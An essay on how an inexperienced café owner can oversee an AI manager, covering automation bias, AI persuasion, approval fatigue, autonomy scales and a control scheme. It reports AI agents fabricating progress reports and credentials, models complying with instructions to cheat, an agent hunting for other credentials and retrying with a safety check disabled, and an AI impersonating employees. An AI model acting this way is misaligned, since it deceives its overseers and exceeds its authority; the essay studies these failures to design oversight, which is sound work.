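The difference came from which suggestions the owners used. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant mentioned cutting prices or paying for advertising, and having the assistant raised that share by almost 12 percentage points. A price cut that brings in no new customers lowers revenue. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the result.

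An AI manager would act on its ideas instead of listing them, which could spare a weak owner from having to choose among them, the step that went wrong in Kenya. But the owner would face that choice again whenever the AI asked them to pick from several options, and a long list of plausible ideas may be the least useful thing to send someone who can't tell which ones are good.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better model might offer fewer bad ideas, but it would still have only the information the owner gave it about the business. Some of these owners may also have struggled because of a bad location rather than inexperience.

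More recent work measures who starts a business with AI's help, but not how well they judge its advice. Using Chinese company registrations up to the end of 2024, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *AI as "Co-founder"* that the number of new firms rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in areas with more AI expertise. Small firms accounted for the whole increase, and the effect was among the strongest for first-time entrepreneurs. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI had led more people to start businesses, mainly alone, but that the number of high-quality ventures had not increased as much. If both papers are right, more companies will have an owner with no business experience and no partner to ask.

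### Invented progress at HurumoAI

A founder who understands business can still be misled about what is happening in their company. Evan Ratliff, the journalist who founded HurumoAI, gave its AI agents email, chat and phone lines. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes agents calling him unprompted to report on work they had never done. He eventually got used to it and assumed that "10 percent of the stuff they tell me is just completely made-up".

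That figure is an impression rather than a count, but if it were right and the invented statements were scattered at random, only 12% of reports with 20 statements would be entirely true.

Ratliff sorted the true statements from the false ones himself. He was unusually well placed to do this because he had created the agents and dealt with them constantly. He also had business experience, having earlier co-founded a company and left when it was sold, as he recalls in Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*. A nominal owner who checked in once a week would have had much less information to check the reports against.

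The agents' notes would not have helped, because they also contained things the agents had made up. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalls asking the AI chief executive, Kyle, about its background. Kyle made up a Stanford education and jobs at two start-ups, and gave the same answer whenever Ratliff asked again. By early 2026, Kyle's memory document was about 300 pages long.

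To check the AI manager's work, the café's founder would need records other than the manager's own notes, such as delivery receipts and till records. HurumoAI's agents date from mid-2025, and newer agents may make up less information, but an owner would need the same kinds of records to find out.

### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias makes an AI manager harder to check, even when good evidence is available. People who rely on an automated system tend to follow its wrong advice and miss problems it didn't flag. The café's founder, for example, might wrongly approve the supply contract because the AI recommended it, or never ask about allergens because no report mentioned them.

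Even a small amount of extra work can affect whether an owner corrects an AI manager. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra work. In most approval systems, approving takes one click, but rejecting requires a written explanation.

The size of the bias varies widely. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine tested online crowd workers on subjects they knew little about and had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing a task from their own job showed much less of it, or none. The café's founder falls between these two groups because they have as much at stake as any expert but little of the knowledge.

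*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, found that people shifted their answers towards the AI's even when the AI was inaccurate. Those with more professional experience relied on the AI less, which protected them from bad advice but could also lead them to ignore good advice. Similarly, an experienced restaurateur might overrule an AI manager that was right.

An AI's explanation can mislead the founder. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI was wrong and explained itself in text, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people who had used AI before. No format was safe for everyone, because the experienced group switched to the wrong answer 59.0% of the time when the explanation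 was a bar chart.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance on an AI when checking its answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A founder can easily check the explanation "The contract costs $120,000 and the account holds $50,000" by opening the contract and the banking app, but can't so easily check a paragraph on the outlook for coffee prices.

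According to the same paper, people rely on an AI less blindly if they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Before opening the AI manager's proposal, the founder could write down roughly what they expect the month's supplies to cost. A novice's guess may be far off, but they can then ask about the difference.

This kind of care is hard to keep up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. People who approve a steady stream of requests stop reading them, and those who no longer do the work lose the skill to judge it. Their position paper draws on other people's research, much of it on software developers. They also warn that people who use AI for a task they never learned, as the café founder does, may never develop the skill. Some of the remedies they propose,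 such as rotating supervisors before their attention fades, would not work for a sole owner, who has nobody to swap with.

### When the AI manager argues its own case

If the founder hesitates over the supply contract and asks the AI manager why it is a good idea, the founder must then judge a case made by a very capable advocate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each debater or model tried to change a stranger's view of a British policy issue in a text conversation, and the strangers rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The debaters shifted the strangers' views by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

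In a later part of the study, AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had made things up.

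So the founder shouldn't rely on a long conversation with the AI manager to check it. The more reasons the AI gives, the more convinced the founder is likely to be, whether or not the reasons are true. Requiring the AI to keep its requests short would probably weaken this effect, though a short request can still contain false claims.

The comparison is limited because the researchers instructed the AI to persuade, whereas an AI manager may have no such instruction, and because most participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, though this would do little to help a founder who had already signed a contract.

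### What owners ask for

So far the founder has been honest but uninformed. Some owners, though, would rather not know how the AI manager makes its money. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a game in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants saw the result of a die roll in private, reported it and earned one cent per point reported. They could cheat by reporting a higher number.

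| How participants reported ten rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They gave a machine an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The proportions were nearly the same in a second experiment, where people could choose whether to delegate. The researchers argue that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without spelling it out, so they can still think of themselves as honest.

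The experiment applies to the café less directly than the table suggests. In the die game, the only way to earn more than the true rolls paid was to lie, but a café can raise its profit honestly, so an owner who asks for profit isn't asking for fraud. Owners also usually instruct an AI manager in ordinary sentences, not with a dial. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The experiment is more relevant to an owner who suspects the AI lied to get cheaper soda but leaves its instructions vague.

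Humans and machines differed more in whether they obeyed. Human agents often refused to cheat fully when told to, even though refusing cost them money. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. All four models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the result suggests a protection that owners of ordinary companies rarely think about, which is that a human manager who knows employment law may refuse an ignorant owner's instruction to break it.

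The researchers could reduce the models' compliance by adding a warning. The most effective warning across the four models was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. This is a problem for inexperienced owners, who can only ban what they know about. For example, someone who has never heard of the Onion Futures Act won't write "do not trade onion futures". A provider could supply a list of specific bans with the service.

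### Teaching the owner, adding a second AI, and debate

Inexperienced owners may be able to learn to check an AI manager better. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were told after their first three tasks which of their solutions had failed. In the next three, they fixed 51% of the hidden errors, up from 28%. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and their confidence remained as unreliable as before.

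Seeing the AI fail may also help people catch hidden errors, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure. When the AI did one task correctly in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so the evidence is tentative.

A provider could use both results by occasionally planting a harmless mistake in a report and telling the founder afterwards whether they had caught it. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. Plain tutoring by an AI is riskier. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people given fluent AI help felt strongly that they understood the material but learned the least. If the AI manager were the tutor, it would also be teaching the founder how to evaluate its work.

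A second AI could do some of the checking. Project Vend's AI chief executive was a poor reviewer, but an AI that only compared signed orders with the bank balance could warn the founder that the café had committed to spend more than it had. The founder wouldn't need training to understand the warning.

For decisions that can't be checked with arithmetic, the most relevant research is on scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One method is debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a less informed person decides. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they weren't allowed to read in full. People were right 84% of the time when they heard two opposing advisers, compared with 74% when they heard only one, who might be arguing for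 the wrong answer.

The advisers in that experiment were human, but *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used language models. Human judges who read the models' debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. So an AI's persuasiveness, which is dangerous when it argues only one side, may be useful when an equally persuasive AI argues the other. Before signing the supply contract, the founder could read a short case for it and a short case against it.

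Debate worked in these experiments under favourable conditions. Every question had a correct answer, and the debaters could quote passages that a program had checked against the story. Advisers debating a café's decisions could quote the contract and the bank statement in the same way, but no text contains the right answer to whether the café should open on Sundays. If both advisers relied on the AI manager's notes, they might both repeat things it had made up.

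None of these experiments put a first-time owner in charge of an AI-run company. The subjects were programmers, readers of short stories and strangers discussing politics, and the Kenyan owners ran their businesses themselves. A direct test wouldn't be expensive. Researchers could give novices and experienced owners the same month of reports from a simulated café, with an oversized contract, an unlawful dismissal and an invented permit hidden among them. Half of each group would also get the bank statements and suppliers' letters. If those documents raised the share of novices who noticed the oversized contract from 20% to 60%, about 25 novices in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test would also show whether experienced owners did better than novices with the reports alone.

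## When the AI manager must consult the owner, and how

The café's founder would miss many of the AI manager's mistakes, so they would get little protection from seeing every decision. A consultation rule sets out when the AI must inform a human, ask for their input or get their approval. Under a good rule, the AI would send the founder the few decisions where their answer matters and send others to someone who knows more. The rule must also cover what the AI does if nobody replies.

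### Four grades of consultation

| Grade | What the AI manager does | Example at the café |
|---|---|---|
| Act and log | Acts, and records what it did and why | Reordering milk |
| Act and inform | Acts, and tells the owner the same day | Taking pastries off the menu |
| Ask first | Proposes one action and waits for a yes | A $9,000 order |
| Human decides | Sets out facts and options, and leaves the choice to a human | Dismissing a worker |

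Telling the founder about a decision afterwards helps only if they can still reverse it. If they hear on Monday that the AI has dropped the pastries, they can have them back by Wednesday, but Monday is too late to learn about a five-year lease that the AI signed on Sunday.

When the AI has to ask the owner first, it must treat no answer as a refusal. If it may go ahead after 24 hours without an answer, an owner who is ill for a week could approve requests without ever seeing them. When it asks the owner to decide, the AI shouldn't start with a recommendation, because the owner could accept it without considering anything else.

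*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists 11 characteristics of a task that affect how someone should delegate it. Reversibility and verifiability matter most for the café. An email is reversible until it's sent to someone outside the company. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A milk order is easy to check and costs little if it's wrong, so the AI can place the order and log it. A human should decide whether to sign a lease, because it's hard to undo and hard to check.

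Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish tasks with a right answer from tasks where success depends on preference, which need a human to say what they want. The founder needs no business experience to say whether the café should play music or open on Sundays, so these are good questions to ask them, even though opening on Sundays may turn out to lose money.

### Published scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user.

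| Level | User's role | How the café would buy coffee beans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The founder plans and places the order, and the AI looks up prices on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the founder can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The AI plans and places the order after asking what kind of coffee the founder wants |
| 4 | Approver | The AI chooses the beans and needs only a yes before it pays |
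| 5 | Observer | The AI buys the beans, and the founder can read the log or switch the AI off |

The same name can mean different things on different scales. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also describes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the consultant is the AI, which acts only when a human calls on it. Two services that both advertise a "consultant mode" could therefore work very differently.

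Feng and colleagues mostly assign one level to a whole agent, but a café needs different levels for different decisions. An AI that reorders milk on its own should still consult the owner before placing a $9,000 order. Level 3 also suits a novice founder badly, because the agent consults its user for expertise as well as preferences, and the founder can offer only preferences. Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they write that the agent needs some idea of what its user can contribute.

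Their most useful point for a provider is that autonomy is a design choice separate from ability. Even a very capable agent can be set to ask before each step. They suggest that an independent body test each agent, certify the highest level of autonomy at which it operates, and retest it whenever its tools change. This would help a founder who can't run such a test. To find the level, testers would give the agent a standby user and increase that user's involvement until the agent succeeded. But the result would depend on the standby user. An agent that passes when an experienced restaurateur approves its orders might fail if the café's founder approved them.

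### Two arrangements in use

Luna, the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, consults mainly when something blocks its work. It wrote that it asks the "Board", apparently the lab's staff, about broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties". In the week it described, it asked no one before ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreeing to sell artists' work on consignment and changing the staff's schedules. When a checkout tool broke, it told the Board immediately.

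Yuki Capital, a small holding company that owns software products and websites, made Claude its chief executive in January 2026 and gave it a file that set out three tiers of authority in advance. Claude could do analysis and documentation alone. It could propose strategy for the products, but the founder had to approve it. Only the founder could decide anything that involved money, live code or messages to customers. Two weeks in, Claude described itself as autonomous "on thinking, not on doing", which fits the file. It also put its autonomy at about 15%, but that figure is a language model's impression.

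The limits loosened quickly. By April 12, Claude was changing live code while the founder slept, according to Yuki Capital's *Yukicapital Board Review 3* (2026), which is also written in the AI's voice. The company put safeguards on some of this work. A daily bug-fixing job could change only error-handling code, and a weekly job that rewrote web pages automatically reversed changes that had made results worse. A café could extend its AI manager's authority in the same way, starting with decisions that it can limit in scope and reverse.

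The same review reports a weakness that a table of permissions can't fix. Claude had recorded five disagreements with the founder since the previous review, but it wrote them all down afterwards and had never objected in a live conversation before the founder acted. An experienced founder might manage without objections, but the café's founder would need them, especially when the bad idea was their own, such as buying a $9,000 espresso machine for a café that sells 10 coffees a day. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because of models' tendency to agree with their users (sycophancy). A provider could require the AI to include the best reason against a purchase in every approval request, although the AI might then write a weak objection each time just to fill the space.

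### The AI has to notice that it might be wrong

Luna's arrangement works for a broken checkout because the tool stops working or returns an error, but nothing similar alerts Luna to a mistaken belief. Luna didn't ask the Board about the attendance policy it had forgotten, since it had no reason to think anything was missing. Agents that seek approval only before consequential actions must first recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem.

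Tomašev and colleagues write that current models tend to be overconfident even when their facts are wrong, and that reducing this overconfidence usually takes purpose-built technical fixes. Suppose the café's AI manager guesses in half the cases where it doesn't know something, such as the notice period in a contract. A rule to "ask when unsure" would then fail in half of those cases.

An AI manager can look up a notice period, but it has to forecast next month's sales. A model that expresses uncertainty about a date may still be overconfident about a forecast, so a provider should test for overconfidence on both facts and forecasts before choosing a model for inexperienced owners.

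There is some evidence that agents ask more questions when the work gets harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

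Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Claude also did the sorting, and mistakes in software are unusually easy to fix. Across the wider range of agents that use Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but the company's example was emailing a customer, which an AI manager does routinely.

It's therefore safer to decide when the AI must ask the owner using facts that ordinary software can read, such as the price, the length of the contract, whether the supplier is new and how much cash is in the bank. The AI would then have to ask however confident it was. It can still ask further questions when it's unsure, but the café wouldn't depend on it doing so.

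### Approval fatigue

Making the AI ask about everything for safety can lead the owner to stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

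Most of the requests were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing a coding task. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

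The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care than a founder with savings at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that constant approval doesn't work, because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes didn't change. A founder who receives 40 requests a day would reach the fiftieth on the second morning, though a night's sleep might restore some of their attention.

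People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to approve a single action. Some of these rejections must reflect taste rather than errors, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch errors. But the difference suggests that the café's AI manager should ask the founder once about the month's purchasing plan and then buy within it, rather than asking about each delivery.

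Experience also changes how people supervise. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A café founder could easily switch off approvals to save effort without having learned when to step in.

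Anthropic's alternative is a separate AI check that blocks risky actions. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, including 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that it let through. The check receives the user's instructions and the action the agent is about to take, but not the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve a risky action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system prompts the human.

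An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. At the café, the equivalent would be an AI manager signing a two-year contract because the founder wrote "sort out our coffee supply". A check that compares the contract's cost with the bank balance avoids this problem because it doesn't have to interpret what the founder meant.

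### When a question is worth asking

Because each request takes time and makes the next one less likely to get proper attention, the AI should ask only when

(chance of error) × (avoidable loss) × (chance that the person asked would catch it) > cost of asking.

Suppose the AI manager wants to place an unusual $9,000 order. There is a 10% chance that the order is a mistake, and a mistake would waste the whole sum. The founder would catch 10% of such mistakes and an accountant 60%. Asking the founder costs $20 in time and delay, and asking the accountant costs $150. These numbers are illustrative.

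| Person asked | Expected loss avoided | Cost of asking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 10% × $9,000 × 10% = $90 | $20 | $70 |
| Accountant | 10% × $9,000 × 60% = $540 | $150 | $390 |

The accountant charges more than seven times what the founder's time is worth but is still a much better person to ask. With the same percentages, asking the founder is worth the cost only for orders above $2,000, and asking the accountant only for orders above $2,500. The founder is the better choice only between $2,000 and $2,600, a range so narrow that the café might as well send every unusual order over $2,000 to the accountant and copy in the founder.

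The chance of error matters as much as the price. If the AI has placed the same order every month for a year and the chance of a mistake is 1%, asking the accountant isn't worthwhile until the order reaches $25,000. A single spending limit for all orders would therefore make the AI ask needlessly about familiar purchases. The provider should estimate the chance of error from the records of many companies, because an overconfident AI manager would underestimate it and conclude that it needn't ask.

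The avoidable loss is what a refusal would save, which is usually less than the price. If the café could resell half of the unwanted goods, asking the founder would be worth $45. Asking after the AI had signed would be worth almost nothing. The avoidable loss should also include what suppliers and workers could lose. An owner with limited liability may leave out those losses, which is another reason for the provider to set the defaults.

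Approval fatigue makes the person less likely to catch the mistake. If the founder's attention fell from 17% to 5%, as the testers' did, the value of asking about the $9,000 order would fall from $153 to $45. The founder might also refuse a good order. If they wrongly turn down 5% of sound orders and each would have earned the café $1,000, the average loss is $45 per question (90% × 5% × $1,000), which reduces the net benefit of asking the founder from $70 to $25.

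This calculation counts only the owner's ability to catch mistakes, which is too narrow for some decisions. The founder of a failing café should decide whether to put more savings into it, even if an accountant understands the figures better. The AI should also ask before risking a loss that would close the business, even when the calculation comes out slightly against asking.

### What the models' makers want them to do

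The leading AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, including several about when to ask, when to stop and how to stay within their authority. If models followed these rules reliably, the café would need fewer controls of its own.

OpenAI updated its rules for models, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should check with the user when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. It should warn people about a bad decision but leave the decision to them. It should support correction and shutdown, and it must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden task or acting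 indirectly. For example, an AI manager that isn't allowed to sign leases shouldn't have another agent sign one.

Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their own products within them, and users decide what remains. A management service would normally be the developer and the café's founder the user, so the service could set a spending limit that the founder couldn't lift by typing a message. The rule about controlling and reporting side effects now has only user-level authority, so a user can explicitly override it. thezvi regrets this change. An impatient founder would be able to turn off a warning whose purpose they didn't understand.

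Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that waiting for a human can take up a lot of time on long tasks. It asks Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making reversible choices, but to take special care before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the lost time. It allows Claude to disagree openly but not to resist correction or shutdown. If Claude can't do a task within the rules, it should report that instead of getting around a safeguard.

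Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which the trade publication THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always follow them. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic recorded one of its own coding agents searching for other credentials after a login error instead of asking. Another failed a safety check and tried again with the check turned off. An AI manager that acted similarly might find the founder's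 personal bank card after the café's card was declined. The café should therefore use a model with good rules but put its most important limits where the model can't change them.

### A scheme for the café

The following scheme is for a café with $50,000 in cash. Its dollar limits are illustrative, and nobody has tested the scheme as a whole. Most of it comes from ordinary corporate practice, and the evidence for the rest comes mainly from software work.

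**Spending limits.** The AI manager can place routine orders within a monthly plan that the founder has approved, and unusual orders of up to $2,000. Anything larger goes to the accountant. The café's total unpaid commitments may not exceed $15,000. Without this cap, the AI could commit the café to $120,000 through sixty orders of $2,000 each. A one-year contract at $500 a week counts as $26,000 if the café can't cancel it.

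A bank can enforce a limit on payments if the AI has access only to a separate account with a small balance, but the AI could still promise money by email. The café should tell its suppliers in writing that an order is valid only with a number from its ordering software, and the software should not issue numbers for orders above the limit. Many larger companies already require purchase order numbers. A supplier who had received this notice would find it much harder to argue that the café was bound by an email promising $120,000.

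Companies with several investors often have a list of **reserved matters**, which are decisions the directors can't take without the investors' approval. The café needs a similar list, but its owner may know less than the manager asking for approval, so each item also needs an adviser.

| Reserved matter | Who advises the founder | What the AI may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, overdrafts and guarantees | Accountant | Compare offers |
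| Leases | Lawyer | Find premises and arrange visits |
| Dismissals | Employment adviser | Record facts such as late arrivals |
| Tax returns | Accountant | Collect receipts and prepare a draft |
| Legal threats and official investigations | Lawyer | Acknowledge the letter and forward it the same day |
| Changes to the AI's own powers | The provider, or someone independent with technical knowledge | Explain what it can't do now |

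The last item must also cover indirect changes, such as the AI opening a new account, obtaining another password, editing its own instructions or setting up a second agent. Feng and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent, meaning one whose goals conflict with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. An AI manager can also ask for more power for good reasons, and a novice would struggle to tell those requests from manipulative ones. The founder could agree to consider such requests only once every three months, with the accountant present.

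The AI also shouldn't make a statement to an official in a real person's name unless that person has read it. Applying this rule takes no business knowledge, and it would have covered the emails in which Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, impersonated two employees.

The AI should send the founder no more than about five requests for approval a week. Anthropic's experiment supports a low limit but doesn't show that five is the right one. If the AI regularly needs more than five answers a week, the provider should improve the rules for routine decisions instead of letting it send more requests. Each request should fit on one page and give the total cost, the last date on which the café can cancel, and the best reason to refuse, with the contract or letter attached. Approving and refusing should each take one click.

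In the weekly report, the bank balance should come directly from the bank and the takings from the till, without passing through the AI manager. The report should then subtract from the balance everything the café has agreed to pay. On the morning after the $120,000 contract, it would have shown minus $70,000. It should also list refunds, complaints, anything the AI has taken off the menu and any action the software blocked. The action log, which Delaware's draft would require of an AIC, should be stored where the AI can add to it but not edit it. Separating spending from record-keeping is an old precaution against fraud. The invented progress reports at HurumoAI are a reason to apply it to software, but no experiment has yet measured how much the separation helps a novice owner.

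The founder chooses and pays an independent accountant, who gets statements straight from the bank and the main suppliers. The AI manager can answer the accountant's questions but can't dismiss the accountant or decide what they see. Two hours of the accountant's time a month at $150 an hour would cost $3,600 a year, and an extra hour a month for one unusual order would add $1,800. The $5,400 total is well under half the $13,000 cost of the overseer, but the accountant wouldn't check menus, rotas or how the AI treats the staff. The founder has to rely on the baristas for these, and they should be able to reach the founder without going through the AI.

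The founder needs a stop control that works even if the AI manager doesn't cooperate. It should block payments at the bank, outgoing emails at the email service and new order numbers in the ordering software. All three accounts should be in the café's or the founder's name. A partial stop would also be useful. It would freeze new commitments but let the AI keep answering customers and scheduling staff, so the founder could use it on suspicion alone. Feng and colleagues treat the design of an off-switch as an open question because it affects when people will use it. The café could test its stop control every three months.

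The café must have a fallback manager ready to run it when the founder stops the AI or the provider's service fails. This could be a barista who agrees to take over for two weeks at higher pay, or a retired café manager. They need a folder, kept outside the AI's systems, with the suppliers' phone numbers, the next four weeks of shifts, the payroll date and the menu's allergens. One day every three months, they should run the café from the folder with the AI switched off. If something goes wrong, such as the bread not arriving, the founder can switch the AI back on to fill the gap.
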